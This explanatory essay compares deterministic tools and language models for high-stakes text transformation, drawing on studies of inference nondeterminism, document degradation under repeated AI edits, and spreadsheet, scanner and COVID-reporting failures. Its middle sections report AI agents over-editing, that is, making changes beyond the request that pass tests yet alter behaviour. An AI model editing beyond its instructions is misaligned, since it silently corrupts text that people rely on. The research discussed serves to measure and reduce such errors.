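# When high-stakes text transformation should use deterministic tools instead of language models

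## What is high-stakes text transformation, and what does a deterministic tool guarantee?

Text transformation means producing a new text from an existing one under an instruction or a set of rules, where most of the content must carry over correctly. Examples include writing an amendment into a statute and moving a program to a newer library. Unlike open writing, such as drafting a speech, it has a source to compare the result with and a rule for what should change. An amended statute normally has only one correct wording, so a different version is wrong even if it reads better. The stakes are high when a small slip, such as a lost "not" or a wrong digit, has large consequences for people who rely on the new text and never look at the old one.

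Legal consolidation is one example of high-stakes text transformation. Parliaments often change statutes by passing amending acts, which contain instructions such as "in section 12(2), for '£500' substitute '£750'". Editors in government offices and at legal publishers apply these instructions to the statute to produce its current wording. Lawyers and citizens mostly read the consolidated version, so an error there can lead someone to miss a deadline or pay the wrong penalty.

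Code migration means moving existing software to a new language, library, build system or packaging format without changing what it does. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Google's advertising business, where engineers had originally stored the ID numbers of users, merchants and campaigns as 32-bit integers. Above about 2.1 billion, these integers roll over into negative numbers, which could have caused outages. The IDs appeared in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files, and Google expected changing them by hand to take hundreds of engineer-years.

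In clinical coding, trained coders read a patient's record and assign standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in it, usually from a catalogue such as the International Classification of Diseases. The codes must preserve the clinical facts but keep almost none of the record's wording, so this task requires more interpretation than the other two. A wrong code can cause an insurance claim to be refused or inflated, and it distorts health statistics.

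A few terms help in comparing methods for such work. Coverage is the share of cases a tool can handle, correctly or not. A method's error profile consists of the kinds of errors it makes, how often they occur, how severe and visible they are, and whether they cluster. A silent failure is a wrong output with no error message or other sign that it is wrong. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can tell a wrong output from a right one. Validators and round trips both improve checkability. A validator is a deterministic check, such as a schema, a compiler or a test suite, that accepts or rejects an output. A round trip applies a transformation and then its inverse to see whether the original text comes back. Where a reference text exists, researchers often report exact match, the share of outputs identical to it apart from spacing.

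### How a rule-based program and a language model work

A deterministic tool is a program that applies explicit rules and gives the same output for the same input. It typically begins by parsing the text, which means splitting it into parts and recording how they nest. For a statute, these parts are sections, subsections and paragraphs. For source code, the result is an abstract syntax tree (AST), with a node for each function, expression and variable. The program then finds the nodes that match a pattern, applies an operation such as "replace" or "delete" to them, and copies everything else. Someone has to write the patterns, which limits the edits the tool can make. Nikolov and colleagues used language models because the edits they needed varied too much from place to place to write out as AST rules.

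A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

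Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution. A decoder picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens scoring 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The leading token's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. A decoder that samples will sometimes pick a lower-ranked token. At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software normally takes the highest-scoring token instead, a method called greedy decoding.

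Direct generation means having the model write the whole transformed text this way, token by token.

### One changed figure, two methods

Suppose section 12(2) reads: "A person who fails to file a return within 30 days is liable to a penalty of £500." The amending act raises the penalty to £750.

A rule-based program parses the statute, goes to section 12(2), and replaces "£500" with "£750". If carefully written, it first confirms that "£500" occurs there exactly once. It copies the words "within 30 days" as a block, so no step could change them to "within 30 working days".

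Given the same sentence and instruction, the model generates "A", then "person", then "who", and so on to the full stop. It generates the "30" rather than copying it, choosing that token because it scored highest at that point. The model can draw on the source sentence as it writes, so "30" will usually score far higher than any alternative. Still, "60" has some probability above zero, and so does an unrequested grammar correction.

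Each word that should stay unchanged gives a language model another chance to make an error when it reproduces a text, but adds no such risk for a deterministic program. If a model had one chance in 10,000 of making an error at each token, and the errors were independent, it would reproduce a 10,000-token statute correctly only about 37 percent of the time. At one chance in a million, the figure is 99 percent. Real errors are not independent, and their actual rate has to be measured. One way to avoid this risk is to have the model write only the edit ("replace £500 with £750") and a program apply it. This is a hybrid pipeline, in which a language model does some steps and deterministic programs do the others.

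### Four properties under one word

People often call a tool "deterministic" when they have something more than repeatability in mind. At least four properties travel under the word:

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output on every run.
- Preservation by construction: text that no rule touches reaches the output unchanged, because the tool copies it.
- A readable rule: a person can read the rule behind a change and trace the change back to it.
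- Refusal: when no rule fits, the tool stops and reports the problem.

A tool can have some of these and lack others. XSLT is a widely used language for transforming XML documents, which are texts with structural tags and a common format for legislation. Saxonica's *xsl:mode* explains that the programmer chooses what happens to a part of the document that matches no rule. Under "shallow-copy", the processor copies the part and goes on to process its contents. Under "deep-skip", it drops the part and everything inside it. Under "fail", it reports an error. By default, it keeps the text but discards the tags around it, which in a statute could lose the numbering or the structure. All these settings are equally repeatable and the rules are equally readable, whether the unmatched part is kept, deleted or rejected. The programmer can also ask for a warning whenever nothing matches, but Saxonica's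 own processor leaves that warning off by default.

| Tool | Repeatable | Preserves untouched text by construction | Readable rule | Refuses when no rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search-and-replace | yes | yes, outside the matches | yes | no, returns the text unchanged |
| XSLT with "shallow-copy" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| XSLT with "fail" | yes | only where a rule copies it | yes | yes |
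| Model at temperature zero, ordinary server | no | no | no | not dependably |
| Model at temperature zero, deterministic server | yes, on one fixed set-up | no | no | not dependably |

The refusal entries in the model rows reflect that no mechanism forces a model to report an ambiguous instruction, although good models often do. A processor under "fail", by contrast, cannot continue.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

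Greedy decoding is not repeatable on ordinary servers, even though it involves no random draw. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers who use its Claude models, says that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0.0. Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

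*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gave the explanation that now prevails. A user's output depends on how busy the server is, because the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics chip) choose their order of addition partly by the size of the batch. The order matters because computers round the result of every addition. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The paper showed that the operations a model uses to generate text give the same bits every time when the calculation and the batch are the same. The order in which parallel cores finish, which many engineers had blamed, does not affect these operations.

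Thinking Machines Lab gave one large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

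When two runs of a language model on the same input diverge, they seldom match again for long. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then again on a loaded server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost no consecutive tokens matched after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical variation in token probabilities is negligible when they are near 0 or 1 and substantial when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. For text transformation, this suggests that plain copying, where the model is nearly certain, should be fairly stable, and that runs will disagree mostly where the instruction leaves room for doubt, which is also where an editor would most want a settled answer.

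Removing the variation slows the model down, though much less than it used to. In the Thinking Machines test, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing determinism could cut a whole server's output by 56 percent. By November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of a standard server, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead for a Chinese open model that had batch-invariant kernels built in from the start.

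Besides batch size, the order of addition can change when a server stores partial results for prompts it has seen before or cuts long prompts into pieces. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this kind of variation in requests sent one at a time, with no others in the batch. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against several such changes. Three of four configurations passed every test with one small model, but all four produced mismatches in every test with another. These mismatches were differences in the raw scores, which need not change the chosen token. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, and its design has a machine-checked proof.

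*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits its proved guarantee to runs with the same weights, hardware, software and division of the model across chips. An office that archives a prompt so that it can reproduce a consolidated text in five years would therefore also have to archive the machine, or something close to it.

### Repeatable and wrong

Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism does not require correctness, so a system can satisfy it and return the wrong tokens every time. In the softmax formula, temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order. Lowering it therefore helps only when the top-scoring token is the right one. Suppose that in section 12(2) the model gives its highest score to the old figure, "£500", perhaps because the source sentence contains it. With the scores in Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the error would appear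 45 percent of the time at temperature 2, 64 percent at 1, 87 percent at 0.5, and every time at zero.

Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office argues in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) that as long as language models generate the most probable text, they will be unreliable on their own for working out how legislation applies to given facts.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that an answer is right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models of several sizes on trivia and science questions. It counted an error as "self-consistent" if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all meant the same wrong thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples did well on the inconsistent errors but no better than chance on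 the self-consistent ones. The models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and answering trivia is different from editing a statute, so the rates will not carry over. But this kind of detector will probably still miss self-consistent errors, since they produce no disagreement to detect. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that among models with similar benchmark knowledge, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes.

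Repeatability is still useful because it lets an editor who finds a dropped proviso in section 40 reproduce and study the fault, and it makes audits and regression tests possible. But it applies only to an identical prompt. If the editor changes one word of the instruction or moves on to section 41, a repeatable model is not guaranteed to treat the new case like the old one. A rule-based tool can also be repeatably wrong if its rule is wrong, but the editor can find the rule, correct it once and run the whole statute again.

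## How do language models go wrong when they transform text?

The earlier estimate of a model's chance of copying a whole statute correctly used an invented error rate and assumed that errors are independent. In April 2026, Microsoft Research published a large experiment that provides measurements instead. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, measures how much of a document's content is still correct after a language model has edited it many times. The researchers tested 19 models on the benchmark, which has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, recipes, Python code, crystallography and music notation.

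### How the test works

The researchers used round trips because writing a correct reference text for every edit in 52 fields would have taken experts a great deal of work. Each work environment has a starting document, usually of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, and five to ten editing tasks. Each task pairs a forward instruction with a backward instruction that undoes it. For a ledger, the forward instruction might be to split the entries by expense category, and the backward instruction to merge them back into one ledger. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the entries, the instruction also requires the model to record that information in a separate file.

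The model then runs a relay, in which each round trip starts from the document that the last one produced:

s(k) = M(M(s(k−1), f(k)), b(k))

Here s(k) is the document after k round trips, M is the model's output for a given document and instruction, and f(k) and b(k) are the forward and backward instructions of the kth task. The score measures how similar s(k) is to the original document s(0), on a scale from 0 to 100. A perfect editor would score 100 after every round trip.

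The main experiment ran ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and cycled through the tasks in shuffled order. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model had no memory of earlier edits. Along with the document, the model received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary files, called distractors.

For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that parses the document and compares its meaningful parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. The program penalizes changes to a recipe's quantities but not to its layout. They built these programs because general measures of text similarity and language models acting as judges measured the damage poorly.

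A model could score well on such a test by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. The tested model had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8 percent of them. In 16.7 percent of all steps it had attempted only part, which tends to make an edit easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. A round trip also cannot show which of its two edits caused a loss, and a clumsy forward edit can score well if it is easy to reverse.

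### How much of the documents the models kept

After 20 interactions, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 71.5.

Python was the main exception, with average losses under 1 percent, according to Microsoft's clarification of the study, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Models generally did better on repetitive, machine-oriented formats than on ordinary prose. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97.3, code and configuration files 95.6, and everyday documents 89.9. The researchers suggest that models are best where developers can train them against automatic checks, as they can with code. A statute is prose, but it is more repetitive and more rigidly numbered than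 most, so it is hard to guess from these averages how well models would handle one.

GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents. The researchers took five documents that consist of lists of entries, cut each to six lengths, and had it make the same edits at every length, without distractors. After one round trip, it scored 97.3 on the 1,000-token versions and 90.1 on the 10,000-token ones. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, and many statutes are far longer than 10,000 tokens.

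Distractors also did more harm as the relay went on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 after ten, from 71.5 to 77.8. For the three other models in this comparison, removing them raised the final score by 2.8 to 8.4 points. A short trial would therefore underestimate the harm of giving a model a folder of loosely related files.

Scores rose quickly between model generations. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ended at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores above probably understate what the best models can do now, though the size of the gap can't be reliably estimated from them. Even a model that lost only a quarter as much as GPT-5.4 would lose about 7 percent of a document over 20 edits, which no publisher of statutes could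 accept without a way to find the errors.

### Rare, large losses

In individual runs, a model would reconstruct the document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. The average scores fall smoothly from one round trip to the next, which can make the loss look gradual. Drops of at least ten points, which the researchers counted as critical failures, account for about 80 percent of GPT-5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's.

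| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with at least one by the tenth | Share of total loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 15.8% | 60.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 21.9% | 68.8% | 84.1% |
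| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 25.3% | 79.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

More than 60 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure, and a minority went badly wrong, so a score of 80.9 does not mean that a typical document lost 19 percent of its content. The main difference between better and weaker models is that better ones fail later and less often, though they are not much better at avoiding small errors.

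This pattern makes a model hard to judge from a pilot. If an office tested GPT-5.4 with one round trip per document, it would see no critical failure in 86 percent of cases, and staff might reasonably start to check less. If the same documents then went through nine more round trips, more than half would have a critical failure.

The kind of damage matters as well as its size, and it differs between models. In 38 of the domains, the elements of a document can be counted before and after a round trip, which separates missing content from altered content. If 95 of a ledger's 100 entries come back and the score is 80, missing entries account for 5 of the 20 points lost and altered entries for the other 15. Missing content made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was altered content. A separate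 analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a smaller difference in the same direction, with deletion making up 43 percent of failures for GPT-4o and 28 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus.

Missing content shortens a document, so counting sections or entries can often reveal it, but an altered figure leaves the length and layout unchanged. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors can be found only by comparing the texts closely.

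In 14,973 single round trips with GPT-5.2, scores were lower for tasks that involved splitting and merging or sorting content into classes, and higher for tasks that involved local changes to strings. These correlations are weak (at most 0.08 in size) and come from one model. Scores differed more clearly with the number of operations in a task, falling from an average of 94.0 for one operation to 82.6 for five. Substituting one figure in section 12(2) of an act is therefore close to the easiest case, while dividing a part of the act into two, renumbering it and updating the references is close to the hardest.

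### Why the losses do not simply multiply

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 percent of the content after one round trip and 71.5 percent after ten. If each round trip had independently kept 94.3 percent of what was left, about 56 percent (0.943¹⁰) would have remained after ten.

| Round trips | Content kept if losses were uniform and independent | Observed score of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
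| 3 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 71.5 |

The two columns stay close for three round trips and then diverge. The loss is 20.6 points over the first five round trips but only 7.9 over the last five.

Uneven losses across documents could explain part of the gap. Suppose two-thirds of the documents survived every round trip intact, and the other third lost 17.1 percent of their remaining content each time. The average would still be 94.3 after one round trip. After ten it would be about 72, very near the observed score, because the vulnerable documents would have little left to lose. The real distribution is surely less simple, but the near-perfect results in Python and the many runs without a critical failure both fit this explanation.

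Task repetition also plays a part. Each environment had only five to ten tasks, so many relays had begun to repeat earlier edits by the second half. In a side experiment on 50 domains, GPT-5.4 ended at about 87 when it repeated a single edit and its inverse for all ten round trips, compared with 67 when the tasks varied. New kinds of edit did most of the damage, and repeating an edit did little further harm.

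The losses slowed but did not stop. When the researchers extended the relays to 50 round trips by repeating the same tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7, whereas the multiplication rule would have predicted about 5.

The two explanations have different consequences for someone who maintains a long-lived text. If losses concentrate in certain documents, it is worth identifying those documents early and handling them by other means. If the slowdown comes from repetition, it is little reassurance, since a statute rarely receives the same amendment twice. The researchers expect that losses would have been larger if every edit in a relay had been new.

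### How far the results carry over

In its clarification, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human intervention between steps. The benchmark measures how well content survives, not whether the user got what they wanted. Strong models lost roughly 19 to 34 percent under these conditions. Microsoft says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, orchestration and domain-specific tools, and that its findings do not show that AI systems are useless in practical work. Letting some models run code and handle files did not improve their scores, but Microsoft warns against treating that simple set-up as representative of commercial products.

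This is a fair limit on the results, since an editor who reviewed each edit would catch some of the errors before the next edit built on them. However, the clarification gives no figures for how much the added safeguards help. Most of them are also checks or tools placed around the model, so direct generation without them is no safer.

The design leaves out some kinds of work and overrepresents others. Each instruction was complete, so no model had to ask what the user meant, and none received corrections. All edits had to be reversible, which ruled out plain deletion, although repealing a section is one of the most common things an amending act does. Reversibility also meant that half of the 20 interactions undid earlier work, which few real workflows require. But the documents were short by professional standards, and greater length made losses worse. The experiments on actual statutes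 described later are a better guide to error rates in law than any adjustment of these averages.

### Changing more than the instruction asked

An unrequested improvement lowers a DELEGATE-52 score in the same way as a botched edit. Researchers who study code have isolated the problem of changing more of a text than the task requires, which they call over-editing.

For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) built 400 repair tasks with a known smallest fix. They took short, correct Python functions, introduced one or two small bugs into each by editing its syntax tree, and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. The smallest fix is to undo the bugs, which changes a single token in half of the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

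In one task, a correct repair changes one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions and other steps that the tests did not require. Both versions pass all five tests. Other models that succeeded on the same input typically inserted between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues measured the excess as a difference between two edit distances:

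excess = d(model's output, buggy code) − d(smallest fix, buggy code)

The distance d between two texts is the minimum number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For a function of 100 tokens, if the smallest fix replaces one token and the model replaces 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. The excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82 percent of the functions, but its excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess.

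Some of these extra changes could be sensible alternatives to the intended fix, so the team examined 100 passing repairs that had many of them. Among the cases they could decide, 82 percent contained unnecessary edits. The bugs that led to the largest rewrites were often easy to fix. Of the bug types singled out for over-editing, models succeeded most often at repairing wrong slice bounds (the start and end points of a piece cut from a list), but they also made the most extra changes there. Zhu and colleagues think models can treat a tiny bug as a sign that the surrounding code may be faulty too.

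Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess in all 50 combinations. The average fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The request takes little effort and is worth making, but about two-thirds of the excess remained. Training worked better. A model trained by reinforcement learning to make small edits had an excess of only 0.050 on kinds of bug that were absent from its training.

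These functions averaged about ten lines, and results on larger tasks are more favourable. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 7,660 successful patches, or sets of code changes, that 18 recent models wrote while working as agents on whole software projects. All three researchers work at Microsoft, and the agents ran in GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product. For each block of changed lines, the researchers undid the change and reran the task's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with the patches that human developers had written for the same tasks.

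On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the extra edits were new tests (61 percent) and documentation (13 percent), which a reviewer may well want. On average, 88.7 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were necessary, compared with 86.4 percent in a developer's. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages, the averages were 79.7 percent for agents and 78.5 percent for developers.

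The result depends on how one decides whether a block of code is needed, since tests miss some of what a program should do. When Goel and colleagues also compared the program's behaviour with the developers' version, the agents' lead of 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified became a deficit of 4.5. That check probably favours the developers, because it uses their work as part of its standard. It seems safe to conclude that patch size is a poor measure of over-editing, and that recent agents don't over-edit much more than people, if they do so more at all.

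The remaining excess still matters where errors can do serious harm. About 11 percent of the agents' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89 percent changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the task. The patches had all passed their tests. The agents wrote 83 percent of the unneeded blocks while making the fix itself, and few were leftovers from debugging, which would be fairly easy to clean up.

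An agent asked to review its own changes found only 36 percent of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code it flagged was needed. Automatic removal, using the tests the agent could see, found 67 percent of the unneeded code. But more than half of the code it removed was needed, and 11 percent of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

The favourable comparison with developers is less reassuring for legal text. A programmer can keep an agent's extra tests in a separate file or delete them, but an extra sentence does harm anywhere in a consolidated statute. Rewording a subsection that Parliament didn't amend is also an error, even if the new wording reads better.

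A model can also destroy content even when every word it writes is correct. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to change the title of a research paper. Before the agent finishes, a co-author rewrites a section of the same file. The agent then saves its old copy of the whole file with the new title, which erases the co-author's revision. The file compiles and the title is right, so there is no sign of the loss. This fault, called a lost update, can affect any program that saves an old copy over a new one, but rewriting a whole file to change one line makes it much more likely. If the agent had written only the title change and a program had applied it to the current file, the co-author's revision would have been kept.

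## How do deterministic tools go wrong?

Deterministic tools lose and corrupt content too. They can fail in three ways, which differ mainly in how easily anyone notices.

Deterministic tools can go wrong when no rule fits the text. Suppose an amending act changes a penalty by replacing "£500" with "£750", but the statute's file has a stray space after the pound sign. A tool that requires exactly one match stops and reports the problem, which an editor can fix in a few minutes. A plain search-and-replace leaves the old penalty in place without warning.

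A rule can also match text it shouldn't change. If the same search-and-replace runs over the whole act, it changes a £500,000 fine in another section to £750,000. The new figure looks as plausible as the old one, so only a comparison with the earlier text would reveal the error.

In the third kind of failure, the rule is right, but the program misreads its input or the world has changed since someone wrote it. Google's 32-bit ID numbers worked for years before growth brought them near their limit. Testing rarely catches such a failure, because the program handles every case correctly until conditions change.

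### Gene names that became dates

Spreadsheet programs infer the type of each entry and store anything that looks like a date as a date. This suits most office work, but human genes had symbols such as SEPT2 (short for Septin 2) and MARCH1, which Microsoft Excel turned into "2-Sep" and "1-Mar". It also treated laboratory identifiers such as 2310009E13 as numbers in scientific notation (2310009 × 10¹³).

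Excel can convert gene symbols to dates and numbers, a problem biologists first described in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) checked 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals. Their script found columns of gene symbols and searched them for dates and numbers, and the researchers opened every suspect file to confirm the result. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 percent) had errors. The affected files contained 23,861 converted names, about 24 each. Even in the journal that had published the 2004 warning, 13.8 percent of papers with gene lists had errors.

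The publicity that followed made little difference. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9 percent) from 2014 to 2020. The rate stayed between 28 and 33 percent every year. It was higher than in the first survey partly because the sample covered more journals and the new script also detected gene names that had been converted to numbers. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so if someone enters SEPT2 in 2016 and later reformats the column as numbers, the gene becomes 42615.

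The available fixes were partial. The committee that names human genes renamed the most vulnerable ones, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Abeysooriya and colleagues still found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms, and which names are vulnerable depends on the computer's language setting. AGO2 can become a date in August on a computer set to Spanish, and in one paper TAMM41 had apparently become "Jan-41" because *tammikuu* is Finnish for January.

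Switching programs did not reliably fix the problem either. In the 2016 tests, Google Sheets left gene names alone and LibreOffice, a free office suite, converted them. By 2021 the reverse was true, so a laboratory that had moved to Google Sheets because of the 2016 results would have had the problem again. The errors were still common in June 2022. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, reported them in 28 of 81 newly published files with gene symbols.

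The tool repaired 22 of those 28 files automatically, because most of the dates correspond to a single gene. The other six had ambiguous dates and no other information about the gene. MARC1 and MARCH1, for instance, are different genes that both turn into 1 March, so the date alone isn't enough to tell which one the researchers meant. In the 2016 survey, Ziemann and colleagues found 166 affected files without that extra information.

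Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions. That is plausible, since a couple of dozen bad entries in a list of thousands will seldom change the overall result. The errors are more likely to harm someone who later searches the list for one of the missing genes and concludes that the study didn't find it.

### Digits swapped by a photocopier

In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine, and the copy showed different room sizes. One room measured about 22 square metres, while the much larger room beside it was labelled 14. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* stresses that text recognition was switched off and the machine was only supposed to produce a picture of the page.

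To save space, the software cut the picture into small segments and grouped the ones that looked alike. It stored one segment from each group and used it in place of the others. If the matching was too loose, the software grouped a 6 with 8s, and the scan showed a crisp 8 where the 6 had been. A lossless version of this method also stores the difference between each segment and the one that replaces it, so the original can be reconstructed exactly. Xerox's software apparently skipped that step, though Kriesel inferred this from the scans and the file format, without seeing the code.

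The wrong digits were sharp and correctly placed, so readers had no blur to warn them. In a second document, a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed because the costs should have been in ascending order. Readers caught both errors because of clues elsewhere in the document, but most numbers have no such clues.

The bug was eight years old by then and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox's manuals mentioned that characters could change under the "normal" compression setting, but the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem. Xerox first recommended the factory default, a higher-quality setting. Within days Kriesel reproduced the fault at that setting too, and Xerox confirmed a software bug that affected every setting.

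Xerox's patch, which began to go out on 22 August 2013, removed the pattern matching. The company had no central list of customers, so nobody knows how many machines received it. The patch could not repair old scans, and where the paper original is gone, nobody can prove which digit it showed. Higham (2014), in *A New Source of Data Errors*, added scanning and photocopying to three familiar sources of error in numerical data.

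One Xerox model made the same errors every time it scanned the plan, while another produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. The second model's errors probably varied because two scans of one sheet never give exactly the same pixels, so the software can assign a borderline 6 to a different group each time. A deterministic program can therefore give varying results when its input comes from a scanner.

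### Positive tests that went missing

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive COVID-19 results to Public Health England, a government agency, which passed them to the national case count and to the contact tracers. On the night of 2 October, the agency discovered a fault in this transfer. According to the agency's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), 15,841 cases from the previous eight days were missing from the published figures.

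Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, blame the lost cases on an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows, so any cases beyond the last row were dropped. Health officials denied this and said that some files had failed to upload because they had grown past a size limit. In both accounts, a transfer that had worked for months failed when the number of tests outgrew a fixed limit.

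The loss was hard to see because patients still received their own results on time and the published totals for the week before the discovery, between 3,277 and 5,599 cases a day, seemed reasonable. Once the agency added the missing cases, the totals jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October. A daily comparison of the number of records sent and received would have exposed the fault on the first day. As a stopgap, the agency began to split large files. Clark (2020), who chaired a parliamentary science committee, asked what certification the spreadsheet-based system had undergone, given the standards that safety-critical software must meet.

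The harm the error caused is much less certain than the number of records it delayed. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas that had, by chance, lost many cases with areas that had lost few. They estimated more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths, but advised against taking the size of these effects at face value. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, used records to follow the affected people and their contacts. Tracing took about three days longer than for other cases, but they found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths among the contacts.

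The later study did find more infections at the second step of the chain, among people outside the household whom an infected contact had met. Of these people, 7.9 percent caught the virus, compared with 5.9 percent in the unaffected group. The study has better data on who was affected than the earlier one, but it includes only contacts whom patients reported. Its results make the estimate of 1,500 deaths look too high, though they don't rule out some additional deaths.

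### One bug, many errors

Two methods with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose an office consolidates 1,000 acts. A language model has a 1 percent chance of damaging each act, independently of the others. A rule-based tool has a 1 percent chance of containing a bug that damages all of them. Each method damages ten acts on average.

| | Language model, scattered errors | Rule-based tool, one shared bug |
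|---|---|---|
| Typical result | 4 to 17 damaged acts | no damaged acts |
| Worst realistic result | about 20 damaged acts | all 1,000 damaged |
| Chance that a check of 20 random acts misses the damage, if there is any | about 82% | 0% |

The tool's worst case is far worse, but a small check will certainly reveal it. Real bugs fall between these extremes, because most affect only cases that meet some condition. If the condition is rare, or arises only after years of growth, a pilot can miss the bug completely. The English transfer system would have passed any test that used the previous month's volumes.

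Once someone finds one instance of a rule-based error, the others are usually easy to find. A biologist who sees "2-Sep" in a column of genes can search for other dates or sort the column to bring them to the top. The 2016 survey screened more than 35,000 files by searching for such patterns, and only ten of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

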